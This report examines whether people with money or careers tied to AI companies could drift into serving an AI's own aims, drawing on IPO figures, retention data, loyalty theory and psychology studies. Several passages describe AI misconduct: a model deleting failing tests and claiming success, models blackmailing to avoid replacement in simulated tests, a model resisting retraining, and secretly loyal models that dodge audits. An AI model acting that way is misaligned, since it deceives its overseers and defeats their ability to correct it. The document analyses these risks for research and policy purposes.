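# When a bet on an AI company becomes loyalty to its AI

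## Who bets on AI companies, and why their loyalty is in question

Many people have tied their money or careers to a handful of artificial intelligence companies because they expect those companies to become very rich or very powerful, much as people once did with railways and oil. In this report, "firm-positioning" means acquiring a job, shares, contracts or favour with an AI company because one expects the company to win.

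Unlike a railway, an AI system may come to have aims of its own, or to act as though it did, and that makes a second attitude possible. Allegiance to an AI means giving weight to the system's aims for their own sake, enough to make sacrifices to serve them without reward. Whether firm-positioning can turn into allegiance is an open question, and it matters most if the system has aims that nobody intended.

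A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. Fortune (2026) named three established leaders: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and several well-funded startups compete with them for staff. People in the industry usually call all these companies "labs".

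A misaligned AI pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users. For example, a model asked to repair software that fails its tests might delete the failing tests and report success. If it tried to repair the software and made a mistake, that would be ordinary error rather than misalignment. The more serious worry is a far more capable system that hides such goals and resists correction, because that system would have a use for human helpers.

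### Employees, investors, suppliers and founders

Employees usually make the most concentrated bet, because their salary, their shares and much of their professional standing depend on one company. Anthropic's staff are the best documented case, because the company had to publish details of what its employees own as part of its initial public offering (IPO) on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026.

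Investors range from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, to the largest technology companies. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, each stake was worth more than $200 billion.

Almost 42% of OpenAI's investors, roughly 90 firms, also hold stakes in Anthropic, according to a WIRED analysis described by NDTV. Backing two direct rivals used to be taboo among startup investors, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Sequoia Capital, which first backed OpenAI in 2021, expected by February 2026 to invest in Anthropic too. An investor who owns part of both companies has little reason to care which one wins, and even less to feel anything about Claude or ChatGPT.

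Contractors include the companies that supply computing power, and some of these are also investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia hold stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI and have signed large contracts to provide them with cloud services or chips. When a customer grows, such a supplier gains from both its sales and its stake.

Some founders build a product on one AI company's model and pay for each use. They may own no shares in that company, yet a price rise or policy change there could put them out of business. *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, warned corporate customers about a milder version of this risk. It advised them to resist long-term contracts to limit "vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave. A startup whose whole product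 runs on Claude has the same problem and fewer ways out of it. It is harder to find out how these founders feel about the model they depend on, and the 2026 reporting is mostly about employees.

### What equity pays, and when

An equity stake is part ownership of a company. Employees often receive theirs as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company sets in advance. If the shares rise above that price, the employee gains the difference.

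Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion units of other stock compensation, according to company filings summarised in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the offering price of $83, an average option was worth about $80 before tax. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, which raised that value to about $94.

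Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, put the total at $232 billion across 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each. That average is misleading because the earliest employees hold so much of the total. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million, while Fore puts the top group at 400 or more. If Hill.com is roughly right, the median employee holds close to $10 million. These are estimates from models, and nobody outside the company has the actual list. In August 2026, Fore reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. Even at the top of that range, it would take about 25 years to earn $10 million in base salary.

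Employees receive little of this money at once because of vesting and lock-ups. Vesting gives them full ownership of a grant in stages, usually over several years at the company, and a lock-up prevents shareholders from selling for a set time after a listing. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. For some of them, full access could take years, and the stock may lose value in that time (International Business Times, *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires*, 2026).

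Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, before either company had listed. But an Anthropic employee who joined recently may hold a fortune that still depends on the share price. That gives them a strong reason to want the company to prosper, but a reason to care about Claude's aims only insofar as Claude's behaviour affects the price.

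### Why people want a stake now

High pay explains much of why people bet on AI companies. Some people in the industry also believe that wealth and social position will soon depend on who owns a part of AI, and will then be hard to change. Their reasoning is roughly that if AI systems come to do most valuable work, employers will need fewer people and it will be harder to get ahead by earning wages. Income would go to whoever owns the systems. Anyone without a stake by then wouldn't have the money to buy one, so they think people should get one now.

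Some researchers hold a narrower form of the belief, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. They think their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, because AI may eventually automate the work of improving AI. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of stock often ask what happens if their luck changes.

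In a January 2026 letter that Fore quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He drew a comparison with John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate, whose fortune peaked at about 2% of the American economy. The same fraction today would be some $600 billion, and Elon Musk already has more. Amodei concluded that the rich should give much of their wealth away, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. A reader could instead take the same forecast as a reason to join Anthropic before its shares went up, though it is unknown how many employees joined for that reason.

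### How loyal researchers are to their employers

If people join a company because they expect it to win, they should leave when another looks more likely to win or pays better. Some do. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. Within a day or so, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, and according to press reports was soon returning to OpenAI, where she had worked before. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the startup within a year. Meta spent heavily on star recruits, several of whom later left. Axios concluded that AI companies can buy researchers' time but have much more trouble securing their lasting loyalty.

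A few famous departures don't show how often people leave, though, and broader counts give a more mixed picture. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki compared how many people joined each company with how many left. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives older figures from the investment firm SignalFire, which checked how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at their company two years later.

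| Company | Technical hires per departure (Nolan) | Staff still there after two years (TechRepublic) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

DeepMind comes last in one column and a close second in the other. The gap is partly due to timing, since DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 and fell afterwards. It also arises because the ratio depends on how many people a company hires. If two companies each lose ten people in a year, but one hires 20 and the other hires 200, their ratios are 2 and 20, even if their staff are equally inclined to stay. Anthropic's technical workforce has been growing at about 152% a year and DeepMind's at 27%, so the first column mostly reflects how fast each company is growing. The second is closer to a measure of loyalty,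 but it doesn't distinguish employees who are devoted to the company from those who are waiting for their shares to vest.

The listing may help to separate them. Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that day, but it is too early to answer the question while most of the stock remains locked up.

People's reasons for moving are more useful than the counts. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale, and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. Others objected to how the job had changed. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research and put more effort into products, and one former engineer complained that people who had signed up for a research lab were now building products for Google. Colleagues also influence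 these moves, and two of the researchers who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, soon followed him to Anthropic. Axios adds access to computing power, a say in what gets built, status and ideology.

These researchers are loyal to a kind of work or to particular people, and some have resigned from frontier companies in protest over safety. Their attachment to any one employer looks fairly weak. Nobody in either account mentions attachment to a particular model as a reason for leaving or staying, though the reporters may not have asked.

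### Amodei's worry about money and mission

Anthropic describes its mission as the safe development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so it has particular reason to care why people join. Axios, citing an anonymous "source familiar", reported that Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. A second Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), attributes a similar doubt about newer employees to a source described in the same way, who may well be the same person. On the record, Amodei has been more positive, telling Fortune that staff have faith "that everyone else there is working for the right reason". He could believe that of the company as a whole and still worry about the newest recruits, but the evidence that he does is thin.

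There is better evidence that Anthropic tries to screen for motive. Every candidate has a "culture interview". One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue, which fits a former employee's remark that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the question was new, but posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, place it in 2025, so it may not be a response to the wealth from the IPO.

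Such a question may not identify the applicants most drawn by the money, because they have the most reason to hide it. One Blind user reported answering honestly that they would not be happy to see the stock at zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching for these interviews, and a coached candidate will know what to say.

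Apart from the problem of coaching, the question doesn't account for applicants who care about Claude for its own sake. It contrasts money with mission, both of which concern the company. An applicant who wants Claude to keep existing and gaining influence would also be unhappy if Anthropic gave up on AI, and might give the same answer as someone motivated by money, but for a different reason.

The first problem is telling someone who has only bet on an AI company from someone who began that way and now serves its AI. This has become more pressing since a public dispute broke out in 2026 over whether humans should ever hand authority to AI systems. Changing jobs, holding stock or being enthusiastic about the product isn't enough to show which of the two a person is.

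The second problem arises even if nobody develops any such devotion. The researchers who left DeepMind for a rival's stock showed that self-interest can easily lead people to change employers. They were moving between lawful companies that pay salaries, at little risk to themselves. Working for a misaligned AI would be stranger and more dangerous, and it is unclear whether self-interest would also lead people to do that if the AI looked like winning.

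## How to tell a bet on a company from service to an AI's aims

Two engineers at an AI company can work equally hard on its model for different reasons, and how they talk about it may not reveal those reasons. The philosopher John Kleinig, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* entry (revised April 2026), describes loyalty as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when that requires some sacrifice. He argues that the test of loyalty is conduct rather than strength of feeling. By that standard, an engineer who talks warmly about Claude all day might have no loyalty to it.

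The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed testing loyalty by whether a person would refuse to follow a rival who beckons. Kleinig objects that loyalty often involves no rival, as when someone gets up at two in the morning to fetch a friend whose car has broken down. In such cases, loyalty shows in how much the person will sacrifice. Fletcher's test is hard to use on AI staff, because an engineer who turns down a rival's offer may only be waiting for shares to vest. Sacrifice is a better guide, as long as nobody will compensate the person for it.

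### Four reasons to help an AI succeed

At least four kinds of people might want the same model to do well:

- Someone who has bet on the company wants its product to sell.
- Someone siding with an AI for reward expects the AI itself to become powerful and to pay the people who helped it. They don't care what it wants.
- Someone with allegiance to the AI cares about its aims for their own sake.
- Someone who favours AI authority on principle thinks AI systems would make certain decisions better than people do. They are committed to an arrangement rather than to a particular model.

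Kleinig gives a historical parallel for the last of these. As feudal monarchy declined, some subjects dismayed by a corrupt king said they remained loyal to the institution of kingship, partly to avoid a charge of treason. Similarly, someone could want AI systems to hold authority and still think Claude unfit to hold any.

A simple formula makes these differences easier to state. Suppose that a person chooses whichever action gives the highest value of

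U = a(own gain) + b(company's aims) + c(AI's aims)

Each bracket stands for how far the action advances the thing named in it, and the weights a, b and c stand for how much the person cares about each thing. Allegiance to an AI means that c is above zero. Nobody can measure these weights directly, and people's motives shift, so the formula is only a way to keep track of those motives.

Someone who has bet on the company has a large a and a c of zero. Their b could be anything, because some shareholders also believe in the mission. Someone who sides with an AI for reward also has a large a and a c of zero, and differs only in expecting the reward to come from the AI rather than the company. Someone with allegiance has a positive c, but may also care a lot about money and the company.

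The formula does not cover a person who favours AI authority on principle. One could add a fourth term for the principle and leave c at zero, because this person would drop a system that decided badly, whatever its aims.

### A company retrains a model that objects

In ordinary work, all three brackets rise or fall together. Suppose an engineer gives up a weekend to fix a fault that makes the company's model abandon long tasks halfway. The fix makes customers happier, which helps the engineer's shares and the company's plans. More people use the model, so if it has aims of its own, it is better placed to pursue them. Because every bracket is positive, U is positive for any mix of weights. All four kinds of people would give up the weekend, so their manager couldn't tell their motives from that choice.

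Someone betting on an AI company and someone serving its AI's aims behave differently only in a divergence case, where the company's interests and the AI's aims call for different actions. Suppose a company finds that its best model keeps doing more than users ask, and decides to retrain it to change this behaviour. The model objects in writing that the change would remove values it wants to keep. Investors have been nervous about the problem, so retraining would raise the share price.

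Parts of this are realistic. Anthropic warned in the filing for its public offering that models used for coding, research and safety evaluations could conceal misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). If investors take that risk seriously, a convincing fix is worth money. There is also some evidence that models can act against such plans. In simulated tests of earlier models, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* found that either a plan to replace a model or a conflict between its goals and the company's strategy was enough to produce harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

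The engineer who has bet on the company would support the retraining because it raises the value of the shares. The engineer may even see the model's objection as further evidence of the fault.

An engineer who sided with the AI for personal gain would have to weigh a likely profit on their shares against an uncertain reward from the AI. The shares would usually be the better choice, especially since retraining might remove whatever would have led the model to reward anyone. If the engineer did help the model resist, they would make sure it knew who had helped, because it couldn't reward someone it couldn't identify.

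An engineer loyal to the AI would oppose the retraining and accept the lower share price. They might only argue against it in a meeting. If they were more strongly attached, they might delay the work or secretly keep a copy of the old model, even if the model would never find out.

The engineer who favours AI authority on principle would ask whether retraining would make the model a better or worse decision-maker. If the model oversteps its instructions, they might want it fixed. If they already trusted its judgment over the board's, they would say its objection to retraining should settle the matter. They would then have to say the same about a competitor's model, so asking them about one is a way to distinguish them from someone attached to this model.

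Even a clear conflict like this one can fail to reveal a weak allegiance. Suppose, leaving the company's aims aside, that retraining would add $200,000 to the value of an engineer's shares, and that she would pay up to $50,000 to spare the model. On balance, she is $150,000 better off if the retraining goes ahead, so she supports it even though her c is above zero. If she had already sold her shares, she would oppose it. A large stake can therefore hide some allegiance, which might only show once a lock-up ends and people sell.

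Retraining would also separate two types of people who might help a rogue AI. An essay on an online forum, written half as an April Fools' joke, calls them "rationalists" and "believers." Rationalists agree with the AI's goals, while believers care about the AI itself and support whatever it wants. In the essay's example, an AI uses nuclear threats to get more paper clips made. A rationalist helps because they want the paper clips, while a believer helps even if they would prefer staples.

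*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI models that hide their goals, makes a similar distinction. Two models might both promote animal welfare, one because it cares about animals and the other because a particular person does, and only the second is loyal to that person.

By the same reasoning, only the believer is loyal to the AI. If retraining gave the model new goals, the rationalist would lose interest in it, but the believer might stay with it or mourn the old version as a lost friend. The forum typology leaves out people who side with an AI for reward. They calculate, but they aren't rationalists in the typology's sense because they care about neither the AI nor the paper clips.

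Opposing the retraining doesn't prove allegiance to the AI either, because people also defy their employers for the sake of other people. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios report that staff at both companies fear their internal systems are too powerful ever to release safely, and suspect their leaders of caring more about winning the race. Some want all new training to stop. An engineer with those views might oppose this retraining because it would teach the model to hide its objections rather than give them up. For that engineer, c could still be zero, even though they would be acting against the company and the value of their own shares.

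### How strong a sign has to be

Clear cases of divergence are rare, so anyone looking for changed loyalties will be tempted to rely on everyday signs, such as how much someone praises a model or takes its advice. Such a sign is weaker evidence when many people show it for other reasons and when changes of loyalty are rare.

Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 staff, or 2%, have come to serve the AI's aims. All the numbers in this example are invented. A weak sign, such as regularly deferring to the model, appears in 60% of the 20 and 15% of everyone else. A costly sign, such as giving up a large sum to protect the model from retraining, appears in only 30% of the 20 but 0.5% of everyone else.

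| | Weak sign | Costly sign |
|---|---|---|
| Changed staff who show it | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Other staff who show it | 147 of 980 | about 5 of 980 |
| Chance that a person showing it has changed | about 7.5% | about 55% |

Of the 159 people who show the weak sign, only 12 have changed. Most people who have changed don't show the costly sign, but it is much better evidence of change because hardly anyone else shows it. Even so, nearly half the people who show it have not changed.

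The result depends heavily on the guesses. If only 0.2% of staff had changed, someone who made the sacrifice would have about an 11% chance of being one of them, instead of 55%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it could well be even lower. The guess that 0.5% of unchanged staff would make the sacrifice is just as uncertain. If the figure were 3%, because safety-minded staff sometimes make the same sacrifice for their own reasons, the chance would fall from 55% to about 17%.

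The weak sign is probably weaker than the example allows, because AI companies now build their work around delegating tasks to AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, AI agents write over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At such a company, an engineer who lets the model decide how to run an experiment may just be doing the job. If half of the employees who hadn't changed showed the sign, an employee who showed it would have about a 2.4% chance of having changed, hardly more than the 2% for an employee picked at random.

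Combining weak signs helps less than it might seem to, because they are rarely independent. Two independent weak signs would raise the chance to about 25%, but someone who is simply enthusiastic about a model will tend both to praise it and to take its advice. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that personnel security practitioners similarly struggle to find valid signs that an employee is becoming a risk.

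### What false accusations would do

At the invented rates above, applying the weak sign to Anthropic's 5,300 employees would flag about 64 people who had changed and nearly 780 who hadn't. An accused employee could lose access to the models, then the job and any unvested shares. Others would learn to keep quiet. Critics of the company would have the most to fear, because a manager could describe almost any objection to retraining or releasing a model as devotion to the AI.

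Such accusations are already circulating. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) repeated a rumour about Silicon Valley that a writer in *The Spectator* had heard. The article calls the story unverified, names no engineer and describes no act of worship. It is evidence of very little except that people find the idea easy to believe.

Treason law has dealt with the same problem for centuries. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that treason by helping an enemy requires both adherence to the enemy and an act that gives the enemy aid and comfort. A citizen who sympathises with the enemy but does nothing to help hasn't committed treason, and neither has one who helps the enemy without meaning to betray their country, for instance by going on strike in a weapons factory.

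Anthony Cramer was a German-born American who met two German saboteurs in New York in 1942, one of them an old friend. FBI agents watched them drink and talk in public places, and a jury convicted him of treason. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because two witnesses had proved only that the meetings took place, and the meetings didn't show that he had given the saboteurs any help. The Court added that a hostile intention is hardest to establish from other evidence when the act is so commonplace. The framers of the Constitution had wanted to prevent two dangers that would also exist inside an AI company. Governments could use treason charges against peaceful opponents, and juries could convict innocent people out of passion or on poor evidence.

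Two years later the Court upheld a conviction in *Haupt v. United States*. Hans Haupt had sheltered his son, another of the saboteurs, for six days and helped him buy a car and seek work at a factory that made parts for bombsights. These acts plainly helped his son, so the case depended on Haupt's intent. The trial judge had told the jury to acquit if Haupt meant only to aid his son "as an individual" and not to assist his son's purposes. The jury also heard that Haupt had said he would kill his son before sending him to fight Germany, and it found Haupt guilty.

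The judge's distinction applies well to AI. An engineer might save a copy of an old model out of fondness, without wanting to advance anything the model was trying to do. Someone who saved it so that it could carry on with a plan would be serving its aims. The act is the same in both cases, and only knowledge of the plan, or what the engineer had said and done before, could distinguish them.

A company can take precautions without the level of proof a treason trial requires. It could reasonably ask a second person to approve changes to a model's training, and apply that rule to everyone. Singling out one employee needs evidence that puts the probability much higher than 7.5%.

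### When the AI is serving a person

An AI's aims may belong to a hidden principal, meaning a person, group or system on whose behalf it acts. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. Customers and regulators can object to a model's loyalty if the company publishes whose instructions the model puts first, but not if they don't know the loyalty exists.

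This complicates any judgment about a human helper, because the one who benefits from the helper's actions may not be the one the helper means to serve. Suppose an executive has secretly trained the company's model to advance his interests, and an engineer who doesn't know this fights to give the model more independence because she cares about its aims. Her c is above zero, so she has allegiance to the AI, but the executive benefits. A colleague who knows the secret might do exactly the same things out of loyalty to the executive, or for a share of his winnings, without caring about the model at all.

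People can also make the opposite mistake, helping an AI while believing they are only obeying a person. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who has an AI secretly make the company's future models loyal to him. He gets the access he needs by telling a few compliant employees that he is investigating insider threats. In a closing note, the forecasters observe that an AI exploiting the executive, with a plan to turn on him later, would look basically identical from the outside. In that case, the compliant employees would be helping a misaligned AI without knowing it.

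A model could even serve a person temporarily, as part of a bargain. A commenter on *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* imagined a chief executive making a deal with a misaligned model, which would then act as if it were loyal to him for an agreed time. Each would be siding with the other for reward.

The same essay suggests that training could also produce a hidden loyalty by accident, such as loyalty to a chief executive. It points to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which looked up Musk's views before giving an answer. xAI described this as unintended. Consulting Musk's opinions is far from working secretly for him, but it shows that a model can give a particular person special weight without anyone having decided that it should.

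Kwon and colleagues propose a research agenda with five parts. Researchers would build models with known hidden loyalties to study, test existing defences on them, and learn which ways of planting a loyalty are practical. They would also check whether an attacker could corrupt the monitoring systems, and look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training. The agenda covers models, not their human helpers, but progress on it would make the helpers easier to judge.

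Hidden human principals are in one respect easier to look for than an AI's own unknown aims, because there are few candidates. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and AI company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 more counting every insider with access to training systems. These are one writer's rough figures, but even the larger number is small enough to check name by name. An auditor could test whether a model treats each candidate differently from comparable people. No such list exists for the goals a misaligned model might pick up in training.

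It therefore makes sense to look for a human beneficiary before concluding that someone is serving an AI, though the search may miss one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors could hardly distinguish models trained to favour a certain politician from ordinary ones, and that knowing the politician's name helped only a little. An audit that finds nothing makes it somewhat less likely that the model secretly serves a person, but it can't show that the model's aims are its own.

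## How a financial stake can change beliefs and loyalties

An engineer who joins an AI company only for its shares starts out caring nothing for the aims of its AI. For her to end up serving those aims, several things would probably have to happen in turn:

- She acquires a stake, such as shares that vest over four years.
- She comes to think well of what she has a stake in, and believes, say, that the company is careful and its model trustworthy.
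- She begins to identify with the company, treating its successes and setbacks as her own.
- Her loyalty moves from the company to the model.

In the formula U = a(own gain) + b(company's aims) + c(AI's aims), favourable beliefs don't change the weights a, b and c. If the engineer decides that the model is safe, she will expect its release to do the company more good, but she will care about the same things as before. Identifying with the company raises b. The weight c rises above zero only if her identification moves from the company to the model.

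Evidence that one of the three changes is common doesn't show that going through all three is common. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five people with a stake go through the first change, one in five of those go through the second, and one in five of those go through the third. Then only 0.8% of people with a stake would go through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Some may skip a change, since ordinary users without shares also grow attached to models.

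### Owning something and thinking well of it

People who own shares in AI companies probably think better of AI than other people do. That doesn't show that owning shares changed their minds, because people tend to buy shares in things they already believe in.

Jha and Shayo (2016), in *Financial Market Exposure Raises Support for Peace*, tested whether owning financial assets, which tie a person's fortunes to the wider economy, would lead people in a conflict to reconsider its costs. Data on existing investors couldn't answer this, because investors choose to invest, so Jha and Shayo ran an experiment that gave financial assets to Israeli voters. They found that exposure to the market raised support for peace.

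That is good evidence that a stake can affect opinions, even on a subject as old and bitter as this one. An engineer with shares might similarly reconsider whether strict AI regulation is worthwhile. But the voters changed their beliefs about what peace was worth to them and their country. The experiment gives no reason to think they would have made sacrifices for whoever issued the assets.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) cites research on squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land through a process close to random. The new owners became more favourable to free markets. This may be motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them, though the owners may also have learned something from owning land.

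The other result is closer to the position of an AI employee. It comes from a laboratory study by Chen and Gesche, which Schwardmann and colleagues summarise. Ninety-nine people took part in a game about giving financial advice. Some advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular asset, which made them about 17 percentage points more likely to buy it themselves. Advisers who were only pretending to like the asset would have had no reason to put their own money into it.

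### Arguing for the company's side

AI staff also have to defend their company to customers, recruits and worried relatives. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions to test how this kind of advocacy affects beliefs. The organisers assign debaters to sides at random, so debaters' existing views don't determine which side they argue.

Debaters learned the topic and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before the speeches, they answered three kinds of question. They estimated the probability of a factual statement that, if true, would help one side. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win in the other rooms debating the same topic. Finally, they divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic. Accurate estimates improved their chance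 of a cash prize, which gave them a reason to estimate honestly.

At the start of the tournament, the two groups of debaters held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the proposing side were about 7 percentage points more confident than their opponents in facts that helped the proposing side. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposing side would win in other debates. Comparison with the adjudicators, who had no side, suggests that both groups shifted by the same amount, so the average debater's factual beliefs moved by only 3 or 4 points.

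The effect remained after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, with a gap of about 5 points on the facts and 8 on confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced and successful debaters persuaded themselves less about facts, but their confidence in their own side was just as biased.

Part of the explanation is that debaters had spent their time thinking up arguments for one side and didn't allow for that when they judged the question. Believing in one's case may also be an advantage, since adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to fit the side they drew.

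Because sides were assigned at random, the result can't be due to debaters choosing the side they already favored. The effect was small, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. But these debaters got a new topic and perhaps a new side every round, while an employee of an AI company argues for the same company for years. The experiment can't show whether the effect would build up over years or level off after the first week.

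The donations matter most for loyalty because they show what people wanted to support rather than what they thought was true. Before the debate, the two sides did not clearly differ in how they divided the money, and afterwards they differed slightly. So advocacy changed people's beliefs more reliably than it changed what they would support, even when supporting it cost them nothing.

At an AI company, self-persuasion would normally favour the company. An engineer who has to argue that a model is ready for release may come to believe it, without caring about the model's preferences. But an employee whose job was to present the model's stated preferences to management might come to side with the model, because they would be arguing its case every day.

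### Whether very high pay changes attitudes less

One experiment suggests that people paid a lot to say something are less likely to come to believe it. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students at Stanford spend an hour on deliberately boring tasks, such as giving 48 square pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then claimed that his usual assistant was away and offered some students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. He didn't ask a control group to convince anyone. Later, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

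| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no one | −0.45 |
| Received $1 | +1.35 |
| Received $20 | −0.05 |

The explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together, in this case "the tasks were dull" and "I said they were fun". Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that the discomfort depends on D/(D + C), where D is everything that conflicts with the statement and C is everything that justifies having made it. Suppose D is 4. If C is 1 for a student paid $1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If C is 12 for a student paid $20, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The student paid $20 knows why he lied and can go on thinking the tasks were dull, while the student paid $1 has a poor excuse and feels better if he decides they weren't so bad.

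Taken at face value, this is reassuring about AI companies. The median Anthropic employee may hold close to $10 million in stock. An engineer who privately doubts that the company should exist can tell herself she works there for the money, so she can keep her doubts. Someone doing the same work for a modest salary would have more need to believe in it.

This evidence is fragile, however. The groups were small, and the researchers discarded the data of 11 students, including some who refused the money or told the next participant the truth. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) warn that people who don't comply are often those with the strongest opinions, so excluding them makes the rest look easier to change.

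Vaidis and colleagues ran the largest test so far of this kind of experiment, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they could refuse and told another to go ahead. A third group wrote about other topics that the university might look into. If dissonance works as most later researchers thought, students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than those who were told to write, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

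Students who felt free to refuse supported the policy about as much (2.60 on average) as those who felt they had less choice (2.66), even though the reminder had worked and the first group reported feeling much freer. Both groups supported it more than students who wrote about something else (2.14). In standard deviations, the effect of choice was −0.03 and the effect of writing the essay was 0.26. The earlier experiment that the team modelled its test on had only ten people in each group and had found an effect of 2.40.

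Students who wrote against their own views also reported more discomfort, as the theory requires. But within the group that felt free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up with the least favourable attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The essay writers may have persuaded themselves, much as the debaters did. Sleegers (2024) concluded in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of the whole method.

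This replication varied how much choice students had, not how much they were paid, so it didn't directly retest the $1 and $20 result. But it weakens the general idea that a good excuse protects people from changing their minds, because students with an excuse changed as much as those without one, as long as they had written the arguments. For highly paid staff, this suggests that what they argue at work may matter more than what they earn.

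The reassuring reading is also doubtful because pay at AI companies differs from the $20. The $20 was fixed, whatever the tasks were like, but shares gain value if the company does well, so an engineer who holds them has a continuing reason to hope the company's claims are true. She may also be unable to use the money as an excuse. Anthropic has asked applicants how they would feel if the stock went to zero for the sake of safety, and someone who said she would accept that can't easily tell herself later that she is only there for the stock.

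Dissonance arises only in people who act against their own opinions, and many AI staff presumably agree with what they are doing, so a study would need to focus on doubters. If Festinger and Carlsmith were right, doubters who joined early, for ordinary pay and shares of uncertain value, should have changed their minds more than doubters who joined in 2026 for very high pay.

### Staying for the shares and caring about the company

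Someone can believe that a company is good without identifying with it. But a stake gives people reasons to stay, and the longer they stay, the more reasons they tend to have. In 1960 the sociologist Howard Becker called these reasons side bets. A person makes a side bet by tying an outside interest to a consistent course of action, so that changing course would put that interest at risk.

An engineer might take out a mortgage that she can repay only when her shares vest. She might move her children to a school near the office, or tell her friends that she joined because this company is the responsible one. If she then resigns, she could lose the house, upset her children and have to explain herself to her friends. None of these side bets has anything to do with how good the company's model is.

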